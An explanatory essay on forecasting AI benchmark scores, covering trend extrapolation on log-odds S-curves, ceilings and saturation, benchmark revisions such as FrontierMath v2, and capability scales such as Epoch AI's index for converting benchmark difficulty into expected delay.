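# Forecasting AI benchmark scores: extrapolating trends, judging difficulty, and turning difficulty into numbers

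## Two ways to forecast a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasting a benchmark means predicting the best score any system will have achieved on it by a later date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people made such forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked how high the top result would be at the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles taken from professional hacking competitions. The survey gave the best score so far as 35%, and respondents had to predict roughly a year of further progress.

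One way to forecast a benchmark score is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a curve to the best past scores and extends it. The other is to look at the tasks themselves and judge how hard they will be for AI systems. This difficulty judgement does not give a score by itself, so the forecaster still has to convert it into a number.

AI companies, government planners and researchers who build tests all use for planning what these forecasts provide, an estimate of when AI systems will reach a given capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards, and a company has to prepare differently if it expects to cross one in four months rather than three years. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask companies that sign this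 voluntary European Union code to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that their existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted by language models and directed and checked by human researchers, recommend that governments tie contingency plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems finishing multiweek software projects on their own. Researchers who build tests have to decide whether a test is worth its price. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing a human programmer on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, a lot to spend on a test that systems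 may outgrow within months.

### What counts as the best score

A system's Cybench score is the share of puzzles it solves from start to finish without hints. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest puzzle and about 25 hours for the hardest.

A benchmark's tasks can change, even though the definition calls them fixed. Binksmith and colleagues promised to judge the Cybench question on the 40 tasks as they stood in August 2024, in case the maintainers replaced some. The maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, revise it continuously. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, one update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks. A trend line through OSWorld scores from before and after that update therefore combines results from two rather different tests.

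The best score, also called the state of the art, is the highest valid published result on a benchmark at a given date. It depends on which results count as valid. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count it because it was a best-of-five result. They accept only one attempt, because a working engineer cannot see the hidden tests that decide which of five attempts is right. Without o3, the best score that month was 62%, so a forecaster who had extrapolated perfectly could still have missed by about ten points through misreading the rules. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a score as an observation of one model, on one version of a benchmark, under one protocol and computing budget, at one date. A forecast has to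 specify all of these before anyone can check it.

The best score on a benchmark cannot fall unless somebody withdraws a result, because a weak new model leaves the record unchanged. A forecaster can therefore treat today's best score as the minimum for next year's.

Scores also have a ceiling, the highest score a perfect system could get, which is below 100% if some tasks or answer keys are faulty. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no system can honestly score much above 93%. The ceiling is harder to estimate for some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Its scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1, and a system that beats the expert scores more than 1. Epoch AI averaged the estimated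 maximum for each problem and got 1.82. Some respondents to the survey forecast a higher score than that, probably because they had not thought about a maximum.

A benchmark reaches saturation when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. Lee notes that leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a gap small enough to be noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this idea into a measurement. They take the scores of the top five systems, s₁ down to s₅, and divide the gap between first and fifth by the standard error of that gap:

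R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when chance alone could explain the differences among the five, and near 0 when the five are clearly spread out. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, which they class as high or very high saturation.

That count needs some care, because Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score anyone has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five systems bunched together at 30% can therefore get a high index, just as five at 95% can. They call bunching far below the ceiling "stagnation" and grant that it is often difficult to tell apart from saturation. A forecaster has to try, because a saturated benchmark has no room left for higher scores, while scores on a stagnated one may jump as soon as a new kind of model arrives. The index is also sensitive to how one counts the tasks. To stop very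 large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error from the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. For an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, with the first system at 80% and the fifth at 75%, this default method gives an index of about 0.85, which is "high", but using all 500 tasks gives about 0.03, which is "low". In their own checks on real benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changes between the two methods, but only 18% of benchmarks keep the same label.

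### Why the answer should be a distribution

A probability distribution over possible scores is a better forecast than a single number such as 60%, because it also shows how likely the forecaster thinks other scores are, such as 75%, which is useful to anyone making plans. A few numbers can summarise the distribution. The median forecast is the value that she thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below. A credible interval is a range that she believes contains the score with a stated probability, such as 80%.

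Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, gave such an answer for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She forecast the longest time horizon that the evaluation group METR would report. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. Her median was 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40, which makes 15 to 40 hours a 60% credible interval. The interval extends further above the median than below it, as one would expect for a quantity with no obvious maximum. For a benchmark close to its ceiling, the interval should usually extend further below the median. If the best score is 70% now, the ceiling is 95% and the median forecast is 88%, the best score can end up as much as 18 points below the median but at most 7 points above it.

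A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 80% of her 80% intervals contain the answer. In the same post, Cotra listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI systems would manage by the end of 2026, and said she expected to be right about four of them. But somebody who quotes the same broad historical range for every benchmark could also be right 80% of the time, without telling anyone anything about a particular benchmark. Forecasting contests therefore grade forecasts with a rule that rewards both calibration and precision. One common choice is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the result lands between 60% and 70%, a forecaster who gave that band a 40% chance gets ln 0.4, or about −0.92, while one who gave it 10% gets ln 0.1, or about −2.30. Scores closer to zero are better, and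 on average forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the survey's group forecast as the median of the participants' individual medians. This is simple and limits the effect of extreme answers, but it discards the reasons behind each forecast. Two people who both wrote 60% count the same, even if one fitted a curve and the other read the tasks and judged them hard.

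### The number and where it comes from

Imagine that it is the end of December and the best score on some benchmark is 20%. Two forecasters say where it will be a year from now. The first writes:

> The score doubled in six months, from 10% to 20%. A year is two more doublings, so 80%.

The second writes:

> These tasks need skills that models lack, like keeping to a long plan and noticing when a step has gone wrong, so progress will be slow. I forecast 35%.

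The first rationale contains a rule for calculating the forecast, which is to double the latest score for every six months until the deadline. If the first forecaster had written 50%, a reader could point to a mistake, since doubling 20% twice gives 80%. For a deadline at the end of June, the rule gives 40%, and the forecaster can also apply it to new data, such as a model scoring 28% in January. The second rationale gives a direction but no way to get from it to a number, so it would fit a forecast of 25% or 55% just as well. Neither forecaster has offered a credible interval. The first could build one by checking how steadily scores have doubled in the past, but the second has no obvious way to do so.

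The first forecaster could still be wrong. The same two data points also fit the rule "add ten points every six months", which gives 40% at the end of the year instead of 80%. If the score had gone from 15% to 30%, two more doublings would have given 120%, which is impossible. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, which the forecaster may have made without noticing. But other people can see which curve was used and propose a different one if they disagree.

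Some forecasters also appeal to a trend without giving a rule for extending it. Epoch AI reviewed the 33 written explanations for another survey question, about AI companies' revenues, and found 22 of them vague. Some of these claimed to extrapolate previous trends but never identified the trend. By contrast, when Cotra forecast a value of 169 for an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, she gave the index's current value, 154, and its recent growth, 15.5 points a year, so anyone can redo the calculation.

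The second forecaster knows something that the first has ignored. A curve through past scores doesn't show why they rose, and if the easy tasks are gone and the remaining ones need a different skill, progress may be about to slow. Forecasters disagreed about this for OSWorld. Those who expected fast progress thought its tasks were engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. The cautious ones thought the tasks required a model to work with images as well as text, which language models tended to do badly. Epoch AI's reviewer later judged that claim overstated, because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. But even if the cautious forecasters had been entirely right about the skill, it would not follow that the best score would be 40% rather than 30% or 55%.

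Expertise does not close this gap. Three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, looked at the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark and agreed that they were exceptionally challenging. But the best score on an "exceptionally challenging" benchmark could be 5% or 50% a year later. Lee has the same problem when he compares MMLU with a newer test, Humanity's Last Exam. The newer test is clearly harder, but it is difficult to say how much harder.

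Epoch AI's reviewer looked into why the survey's median forecast for Cybench had turned out too low. A few dozen respondents had explained their forecasts, and some, instead of extending the existing trend, were "gesturing to how they expect the benchmark to be quite hard". The reviewer added that it was not very clear how this turned into a quantitative forecast.

The forecasters who judged the benchmark hard may have reached their numbers in different ways. They could have started from the trend and lowered it, recalled how long models took to do well on another benchmark that had looked as hard, or picked a round figure that felt suitably low. In the invented case above, halving the gain that the first forecaster expects would give 50%, and a remembered benchmark could give almost anything. These procedures can disagree by tens of points, and all of them are equally consistent with judging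 the benchmark hard.

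## Extending a benchmark's own past scores

Extending a trend takes a few minutes of arithmetic once the forecaster has decided which scores to use, how far back to go and what shape of curve to draw. Epoch AI used a typical method in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It gathered scores from leaderboards and model announcements, kept those that were plausibly the best when they came out, fitted an S-shaped curve to them by date, and extended the curve with a range around it. The fit used only scores and dates, leaving out other data such as the amount of computing power behind each model.

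### Choosing the scores

A forecaster must first decide which results to count. Epoch AI's mathematics charts leave out specialised systems such as AlphaProof, although AlphaProof did well on olympiad problems before any general-purpose model did. Its SWE-bench Verified chart includes scores companies obtained by private methods, though Epoch AI reports that the public leaderboard alone would give a similar trend. Published figures can also change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, but a later update raised it to 72.6%.

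The forecaster then puts the results in date order and keeps each one that beats all earlier results. If the scores are 20%, 14%, 31%, 28% and 35%, she keeps 20%, 31% and 35%. The other two may come from small or cheap models, which are little help in predicting the best score. This filter favours lucky results, since a model is more likely to stay in the data if it happened to have a good run.

She also has to choose a time window. A long window gives her more points, but the older ones may come from a period when progress was slower or faster than it is now. A short window avoids this problem but leaves her with very few points.

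### Log-odds and the S-curve

The simplest curve is a straight line, which adds the same number of points every month and eventually passes 100%. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again towards a ceiling. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), benchmark scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped path over time. A benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and early models solve only the few easiest. As models improve, they start solving the many tasks of medium difficulty, and the score climbs quickly until only the hardest are left. If a benchmark had many easy tasks, many very hard ones and nothing in between, its scores would probably rise, stall and rise again, and an S-curve would fit badly.

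An S-curve is awkward to extend by hand, but a change of scale turns it into a straight line. Write the score p as a fraction, so that 20% is 0.2. Its odds are p/(1 − p), the ratio of tasks passed to tasks failed, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 88% has about 2. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, because the second step halves the failure rate. If log-odds grow by the same amount every month, the score follows an S-curve.

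The formula assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing already earns 25%, and faulty answer keys can keep the ceiling below 100%. With a floor f and a ceiling c, the log-odds of a score s become

ln((s − f) / (c − s))

The forecaster converts each record score to log-odds, fits a straight line to the results, extends the line to the deadline and converts the value there back to a percentage. The usual fitting method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors.

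### A worked example

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 35% in six months, and a forecaster wants to predict the best score twelve months after the 35% result. Random guessing would score 0%, so that is the floor.

By a straight line, the score gained 15 points in six months and will gain 30 in the next twelve, which gives 65%.

For an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of 20% are ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.62 − 0.77 = −1.39, and the log-odds of 35% are ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62. The gain is 0.77 in six months. Another twelve months at that rate would add twice that gain, so the forecast is −0.62 + 2 × 0.77, or about 0.92 in log-odds. This converts back to a score of 1/(1 + e^(−0.92)), or about 71%.

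Now suppose that a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, so the ceiling is 90%. The log-odds of the first score become ln(20/70) = −1.25, and those of the second become ln(35/55) = −0.45. The gain is 0.80, and two more gains bring the log-odds to about 1.15. This corresponds to 76% of the ceiling, or a score of about 68%.

| Curve | 12 months on | 24 months on |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 65% | 95% |
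| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 71% | 92% |
| S-curve, ceiling 90% | 68% | 85% |

After a year, both S-curves give a higher score than the straight line, although people often expect an S-curve to be the cautious choice. This is because a score of 35% is still on the part of the curve that is getting steeper. The S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gains about 19 points in the next six months, compared with 15 in the last six. The S-curves slow down later, and after two years the straight line is the highest of the three.

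All three forecasts are probably a little high for a fixed deadline. The curve passes through record scores on the dates models set them, but the best score doesn't change between records. If a new record arrives every two months, the best score on a random day is about a month behind the curve, which puts it about three points below the curve in the 71% case.

### Attaching an interval

Resampling gives the forecaster a range. If she has eight record scores, she draws eight at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. She fits the curve to these scores and extends it to get a forecast. She repeats this a thousand times and takes the middle 80% of the forecasts as an 80% interval.

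With only two scores to resample, half of the draws would pick the same score twice and give no line. She can resample the tasks instead. If the invented benchmark has 300 tasks, the models passed 60 and 105 of them, but with other tasks of the same kind the counts might have been 55 and 111. Redrawing both counts many times, as if they were independent, gives an 80% interval of about 58% to 82% around the forecast of 71%. With only 40 tasks, the number in Cybench, the interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%, which is too wide to be much use. These intervals are somewhat too wide because both models were tested on the same tasks, and a set of tasks that happens to be easy tends to raise both scores. Redrawing whole tasks, with both models' results on each task kept together, corrects for this.

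Resampling accounts for luck but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. The forecaster can account for some of that possibility by varying her other choices in each repetition, such as by drawing the ceiling at random from between 85% and 100%. Epoch AI calculated its ranges differently, from how far past scores lay from the fitted curve, and it warns that the real uncertainty is wider than those ranges.

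### Scores near zero

Suppose the best score on a test of 300 problems doubles from 1% to 2% in six months. That means one model solved three problems and the next solved six. If luck alone moves each count by about its square root, the gain of three problems has a standard error of about three problems.

The slope is therefore mostly noise, and extending it makes the noise bigger. The second model solved six problems, and from that an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% forecasts a score of 8% after another twelve months. The forecast would be 2% if the model had solved four problems and 17% if it had solved eight.

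A score of exactly 0% is worse, because its log-odds are minus infinity. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which uses log-odds to predict a model's missing scores from its scores on other benchmarks, moves such scores slightly away from the end of the scale. The size of that adjustment may not matter much for that purpose, but it can change a trend forecast a lot. For example, if the first score is 0% and the second, six months later, is 2%, replacing the zero with 0.5% gives an S-curve that reaches 25% after another twelve months, while replacing it with 0.1% gives one that reaches 89%.

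Epoch AI thinks scores become fairly predictable once they rise clearly above chance, and that the S-curve has worked best as a baseline once scores are in the middle of the range. On PutnamBench, a test of formal proofs for university competition problems, it saw early signs of progress but not enough to be confident in a timeline.

### Scores near the ceiling

When scores are near the top of the scale, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. Suppose the best score has risen from 80% to 86% in six months, and we want to predict when it will pass 90%. Those two scores fit an S-curve equally well with a ceiling of 100%, 91% or 90%. The curve passes 90% in about five months if the ceiling is 100%, in almost a year if it is 91%, and never if it is 90%.

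A forecaster could try to estimate a benchmark's ceiling from its past scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three curves to the seven to ten record scores on each of five well-known benchmarks: a straight line, the standard S-curve, and the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it left its floor. For MMLU, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 94%, close to the maximum of about 93% that its faulty questions allow. For HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

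The fits also give little help in choosing between curves. Krakauer compared them by AIC, which is lower when a curve fits the data more closely and higher when it has more adjustable parameters, so lower is better. Analysts usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as weak evidence, and the AIC values for the three MMLU curves were 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the straight line had the lowest AIC by a clear margin of 7.5, but it is still the wrong curve to extend for long because it must eventually pass 100%.

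The same dispute arises over quantities with no ceiling, such as the time horizons that METR measures. METR fits an exponential to them, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an S-curve.

### Short records and new training methods

With two or three scores, how far back the forecaster looks can matter more than which curve she fits. Suppose that, in the earlier example with scores of 20% and 35%, she finds an older score from six months before the first. If it was 18%, fitting a least-squares line to all three log-odds lowers the forecast from 71% to 54%. If it was 8%, the forecast rises to 78%. She might reasonably leave out the older score if she thinks progress has changed pace since then, but that is a judgement about AI progress, and in the 18% case it raises the forecast by 17 points.

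Sometimes there is good reason to think the pace has changed. In late 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI describes the effect on several benchmarks as a breakthrough, and says such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict. A curve fitted to earlier scores would have missed the jump, while a curve fitted across it can overshoot by projecting a single improvement forward as a continuing rate. If half of the gain from 20% to 35% came from a new method that can only arrive once, the S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 54% a year later. If another new method doubles the pace from now on, it gives 92%.

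A slowdown can mislead in the same way. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which came from three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved, reached its limits and gave way to a better one. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft speeds as they levelled off would have shown a convincing ceiling far below the speed of a jet. If scores on a benchmark flatten at 60% and its answer keys are sound, the forecaster has to decide whether they have reached the limit of the test or of one training method.

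### How much of a curve is judgement

Extrapolating a trend still requires the forecaster to judge which results to count, how far back to go, what shape the curve has and where it stops. For RE-Bench, Epoch AI also had to pick a maximum score, and its curve in *AI in 2030* uses 1.5, the low end of the estimates, instead of the average of 1.82. Epoch AI says the choice had little effect because scores were still far below either figure.

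Every extrapolation relies on judgement to some degree. Even the decision to extrapolate depends partly on a view of which tasks the same methods will keep improving scores on. But a reader can work out how much each judgement matters. In the worked example, setting the ceiling at 90% instead of 100% changes the forecast by three points.

### When the test changes

Extending past scores assumes that they measure the same thing throughout, which was recently not true of FrontierMath. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the full set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch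 AI's posts, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

A forecaster who put scores from the old and corrected versions on one trend line would count the correction as progress and overestimate the slope. She might also have assumed too high a ceiling for the old version. If no system could get credit for the third of problems with fatal errors, the maximum score on that version was about 67%. In the worked example, using a 67% ceiling lowers the forecast from 71% to 59%.

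Epoch AI dealt with this by treating the versions as two benchmarks, which have separate entries in *Included benchmarks*, the list behind its capability index. Epoch AI also scored some older models on the new version, so a forecaster can rebuild part of the history from scores on the same test.

Where nobody has done that, scores from models tested on both versions can be used to convert between them. Costa tried this with six models tested on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. In log-odds, a one-unit difference between two models on MMLU corresponded to a difference of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, so subtracting a constant would roughly convert one scale into the other. In percentages, the figure was 1.31, so subtracting a constant would not work. Six models are too few to confirm that the log-odds figure is close to 1. Its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa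 estimates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 23 shared models.

Elicitation, the effort put into tools, prompts and computing time to get the best score from a given model, can also change while the tasks stay the same. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), more computing time, or a different set of problems (180 in one case and 290 in the other). OpenAI had also tested a slightly different, pre-release version of the model.

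The smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of over 32% with a Python tool to Epoch AI's 11% with its own scaffold.

The difference between 10% and 25% is 1.10 in log-odds, while six months of progress in the worked example came to 0.77. So a switch from independent to in-house scores partway through a series can look like more than half a year of progress. The opposite switch can look like a standstill, because a forecaster who tracks only record scores would keep the 25% and discard every independent score until one beat it. She is better off keeping two series and extending the one that the forecasting question will use. That often leaves very few points in each, which is one reason to pool evidence from many benchmarks on a single scale.

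## Forecasting through a scale shared by many benchmarks

A capability scale gives each AI system a single number, which researchers estimate from its scores on many benchmarks. A forecaster can extend the trend in these numbers and work out what score it implies on the benchmark in her question. The scale also gives each benchmark a number for its difficulty, so she can convert a claim that one benchmark is harder than another into a number of months.

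### Capability, difficulty and steepness

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses about the simplest model that could work. It predicts a system's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ turns log-odds into a score, so the log-odds of the score equal a(C − D). A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has log-odds of 0 and scores 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares this to chess, where players and puzzles are rated on the same scale.

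The steepness, a, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. It is large if they are about equally hard, because a small rise in capability then takes the score from near 0% to near 100%, and small if the benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones, because the score then climbs slowly as capability rises. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for people who build tests. Tasks of similar difficulty separate systems well, but only over a narrow range of capability, while tasks of varied difficulty cover a wider range but give noisier results because there are few tasks at each level.

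### Estimating everything together

C, D and a have to be inferred from the scores of several systems on the same benchmarks, because they can't be observed directly. Suppose for simplicity that two benchmarks have a steepness of 1. System X scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second, while system Y scores 88% and 50%. In log-odds, X's scores are 0 and −2, and Y's are 2 and 0. The second benchmark must therefore be 2 units harder than the first, and Y must be 2 units more capable than X.

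Suppose that system Z scores 73% on the second benchmark and nobody has tried it on the first. A score of 73% has log-odds of about 1, which puts Z 1 unit above Y and 3 above X. The model predicts that Z would score 95% on the first benchmark.

Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they do little to connect one benchmark to another. Those connections matter because a few shared models aren't enough to relate two tests precisely, as Costa found with the six shared by MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

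The scores alone cannot determine the scale. Adding ten to every C and every D leaves the gaps between them, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every a also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The analyst therefore has to set two numbers arbitrarily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

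Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, for which Cotra forecast a value of 169. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is otherwise arbitrary and has no maximum, and that five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. It also says that Epoch AI may revisit the two anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive, so a forecasting question about the index should specify which edition it will use.

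The index now uses a more elaborate fitting method than the original paper did. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it treats each score as a draw from a probability distribution centred on the predicted score. The distribution is widest for predictions of 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and the interval for any other model shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

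### Extending the frontier

This calculation doesn't use release dates, but when *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* plots the capability of each record-setting model against its release date, the points lie close to a straight line. The line rises by 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and removing random sets of benchmarks hardly changes the median slope. Linear growth in capability also produces the S-curves of the previous section, because if C grows by g units per year, the log-odds on each benchmark grow by a × g per year.

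Epoch AI finds that record scores on the index have grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, using data from 1 September 2026. It fitted a line to 13 record-setting models, from OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. The line reaches 169.9 when extended to 31 December 2026, and the 90% interval for a record-setting model released on that date is 166.2 to 176.3. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and then allowing for the scatter of individual models around each line.

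The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* splits the record at April 2024 instead and finds growth of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The change of pace matters far more than the difference between 14 and 15. Models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by only 6 points a year. Extending their trend to June 2026 gives about 144, almost 19 points below Claude Fable 5's score. In a shorter test of the same kind, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

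One strong model at the end of the record can also change the slope a lot. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarizes an analysis in which Anthropic added Claude Mythos Preview to a similar index of its own. Growth was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast after the break in the trend as before it, depending on which earlier model marked the break. Mythos Preview's position was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

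### Turning difficulty into delay

If the frontier rises steadily, each benchmark has a date on which the frontier reaches its difficulty, and the best score should be about 50% on that date. A harder benchmark has a later date, and the gap between the two is

extra delay = extra difficulty / yearly growth in capability

At 14 points a year, a benchmark that is ten points harder reaches 50% about eight and a half months later. The delay is eight months at 15 points a year, and would have been 20 months at the earlier models' rate of 6 points a year. So a benchmark's difficulty in points is fairly stable, but the resulting delay in months depends on how fast AI is improving.

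The formula also works for scores other than 50% if both benchmarks have the same steepness. In the previous section's example, log-odds rose by 0.77 in six months, or 1.54 a year. If capability was growing at 14 points a year, that benchmark had a steepness of 0.11 per point. Its score would rise from 50% to 80% in about 11 months. A benchmark twice as steep would take between five and six months. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty parameter can therefore reach 50% on the same day and have very different scores six months later.

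The scale also gives the difference in scores between benchmarks of different difficulty on a fixed date, which depends on the starting score. With a steepness of 0.11, ten extra points of difficulty lower the log-odds by 1.1. This reduces a score of 90% to 75%, 50% to 25%, and 10% to less than 4%.

This helps compare the two forecasts from the first section, which were 80% and 35% for the same benchmark. At a steepness of 0.11, they are about 18 index points apart, or nearly 16 months of progress. The second forecaster, who said the tasks are hard, is therefore predicting that the benchmark will run nearly 16 months behind the first forecaster's trend. She can compare that delay with how late other hard benchmarks have been.

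A forecaster can also use the scale for a benchmark with no history. Suppose one appears in June 2026 and its makers test two existing systems on it. The first, at 150 on the index, scores 12%, and the second, at 160, scores 29%. The log-odds differ by 1.10 over ten points, so the steepness is 0.11. The second system's log-odds are −0.90, which puts the benchmark's difficulty about 8 points above that system, at 168. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026.

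The line's value for the end of December, 169.9, gives a score of 55%, and the ends of the 90% interval give 45% and 71%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the forecaster estimated both the steepness and the difficulty from only two scores. She can improve those estimates within days by running more old models, including weak ones that never set a record. Those models were of little use when she extended a benchmark's record scores by date.

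### When every score is near zero

The method helps least with benchmarks that no system can do yet, which are often the ones people most want forecasts for. Suppose the best system, at 162 on the index, solves none of 300 problems. Its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would fail all 300 about one time in twenty. A score of 1% is −4.6 in log-odds. If the steepness is 0.11, the benchmark's difficulty is at least 42 points above the system, and a score of 50% is at least three years away. If the steepness is 0.3, the difficulty is at least 15 points above the system, and a score of 50% could come in 13 months.

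A row of zeros contains no information about the steepness, so even this minimum depends on an assumed value for it. The zeros set no maximum, because a benchmark that is 60 points too hard produces the same results as one that is 600 points too hard.

The fitting procedure still has to return a value for D. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that its values for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because most of the scores behind them lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Epoch AI's newer fit allows a very wide range of difficulties and uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much steepness usually varies. In effect, when systems almost always fail a benchmark, its estimated steepness is based on the other benchmarks.

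The choice of curve is also hard to check there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the cut-off line for 86.8%, and both predicted scores held back from the fit about equally well. But the S-curve always gives a weak system some small chance of success, while the cut-off line gives exactly zero below a certain capability.

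A forecast that uses a borrowed steepness can be far off, as it would have been for Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on them in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June. Fable 5 is 12.5 points above Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, so a forecaster who assumed a steepness of 0.11 would have expected it to score 30% at most. The actual scores imply a steepness of at least 0.33.

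Some of that jump may come from Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark, if the score for Opus 4.5 predates it. But GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the tier and is 4 points below Claude Fable 5 on the index, which still implies a steepness of about 0.23. At that steepness, the forecast would have been up to 66%.

So a forecaster who sees only zeros needs another source for D and a. She could read the tasks and compare them with those of benchmarks whose difficulty is already well estimated in the fit. She can then express her judgement of the new benchmark's difficulty in points.

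### A backtest of six methods

Forecasters had used capability numbers in this way before Epoch AI built its index. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related scores to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. He found that he could predict average performance across many tasks, but not on individual tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single number per model accounts for around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. That number is the first principal component, a weighted sum of a model's scores that uses the weights that best capture the differences between models.

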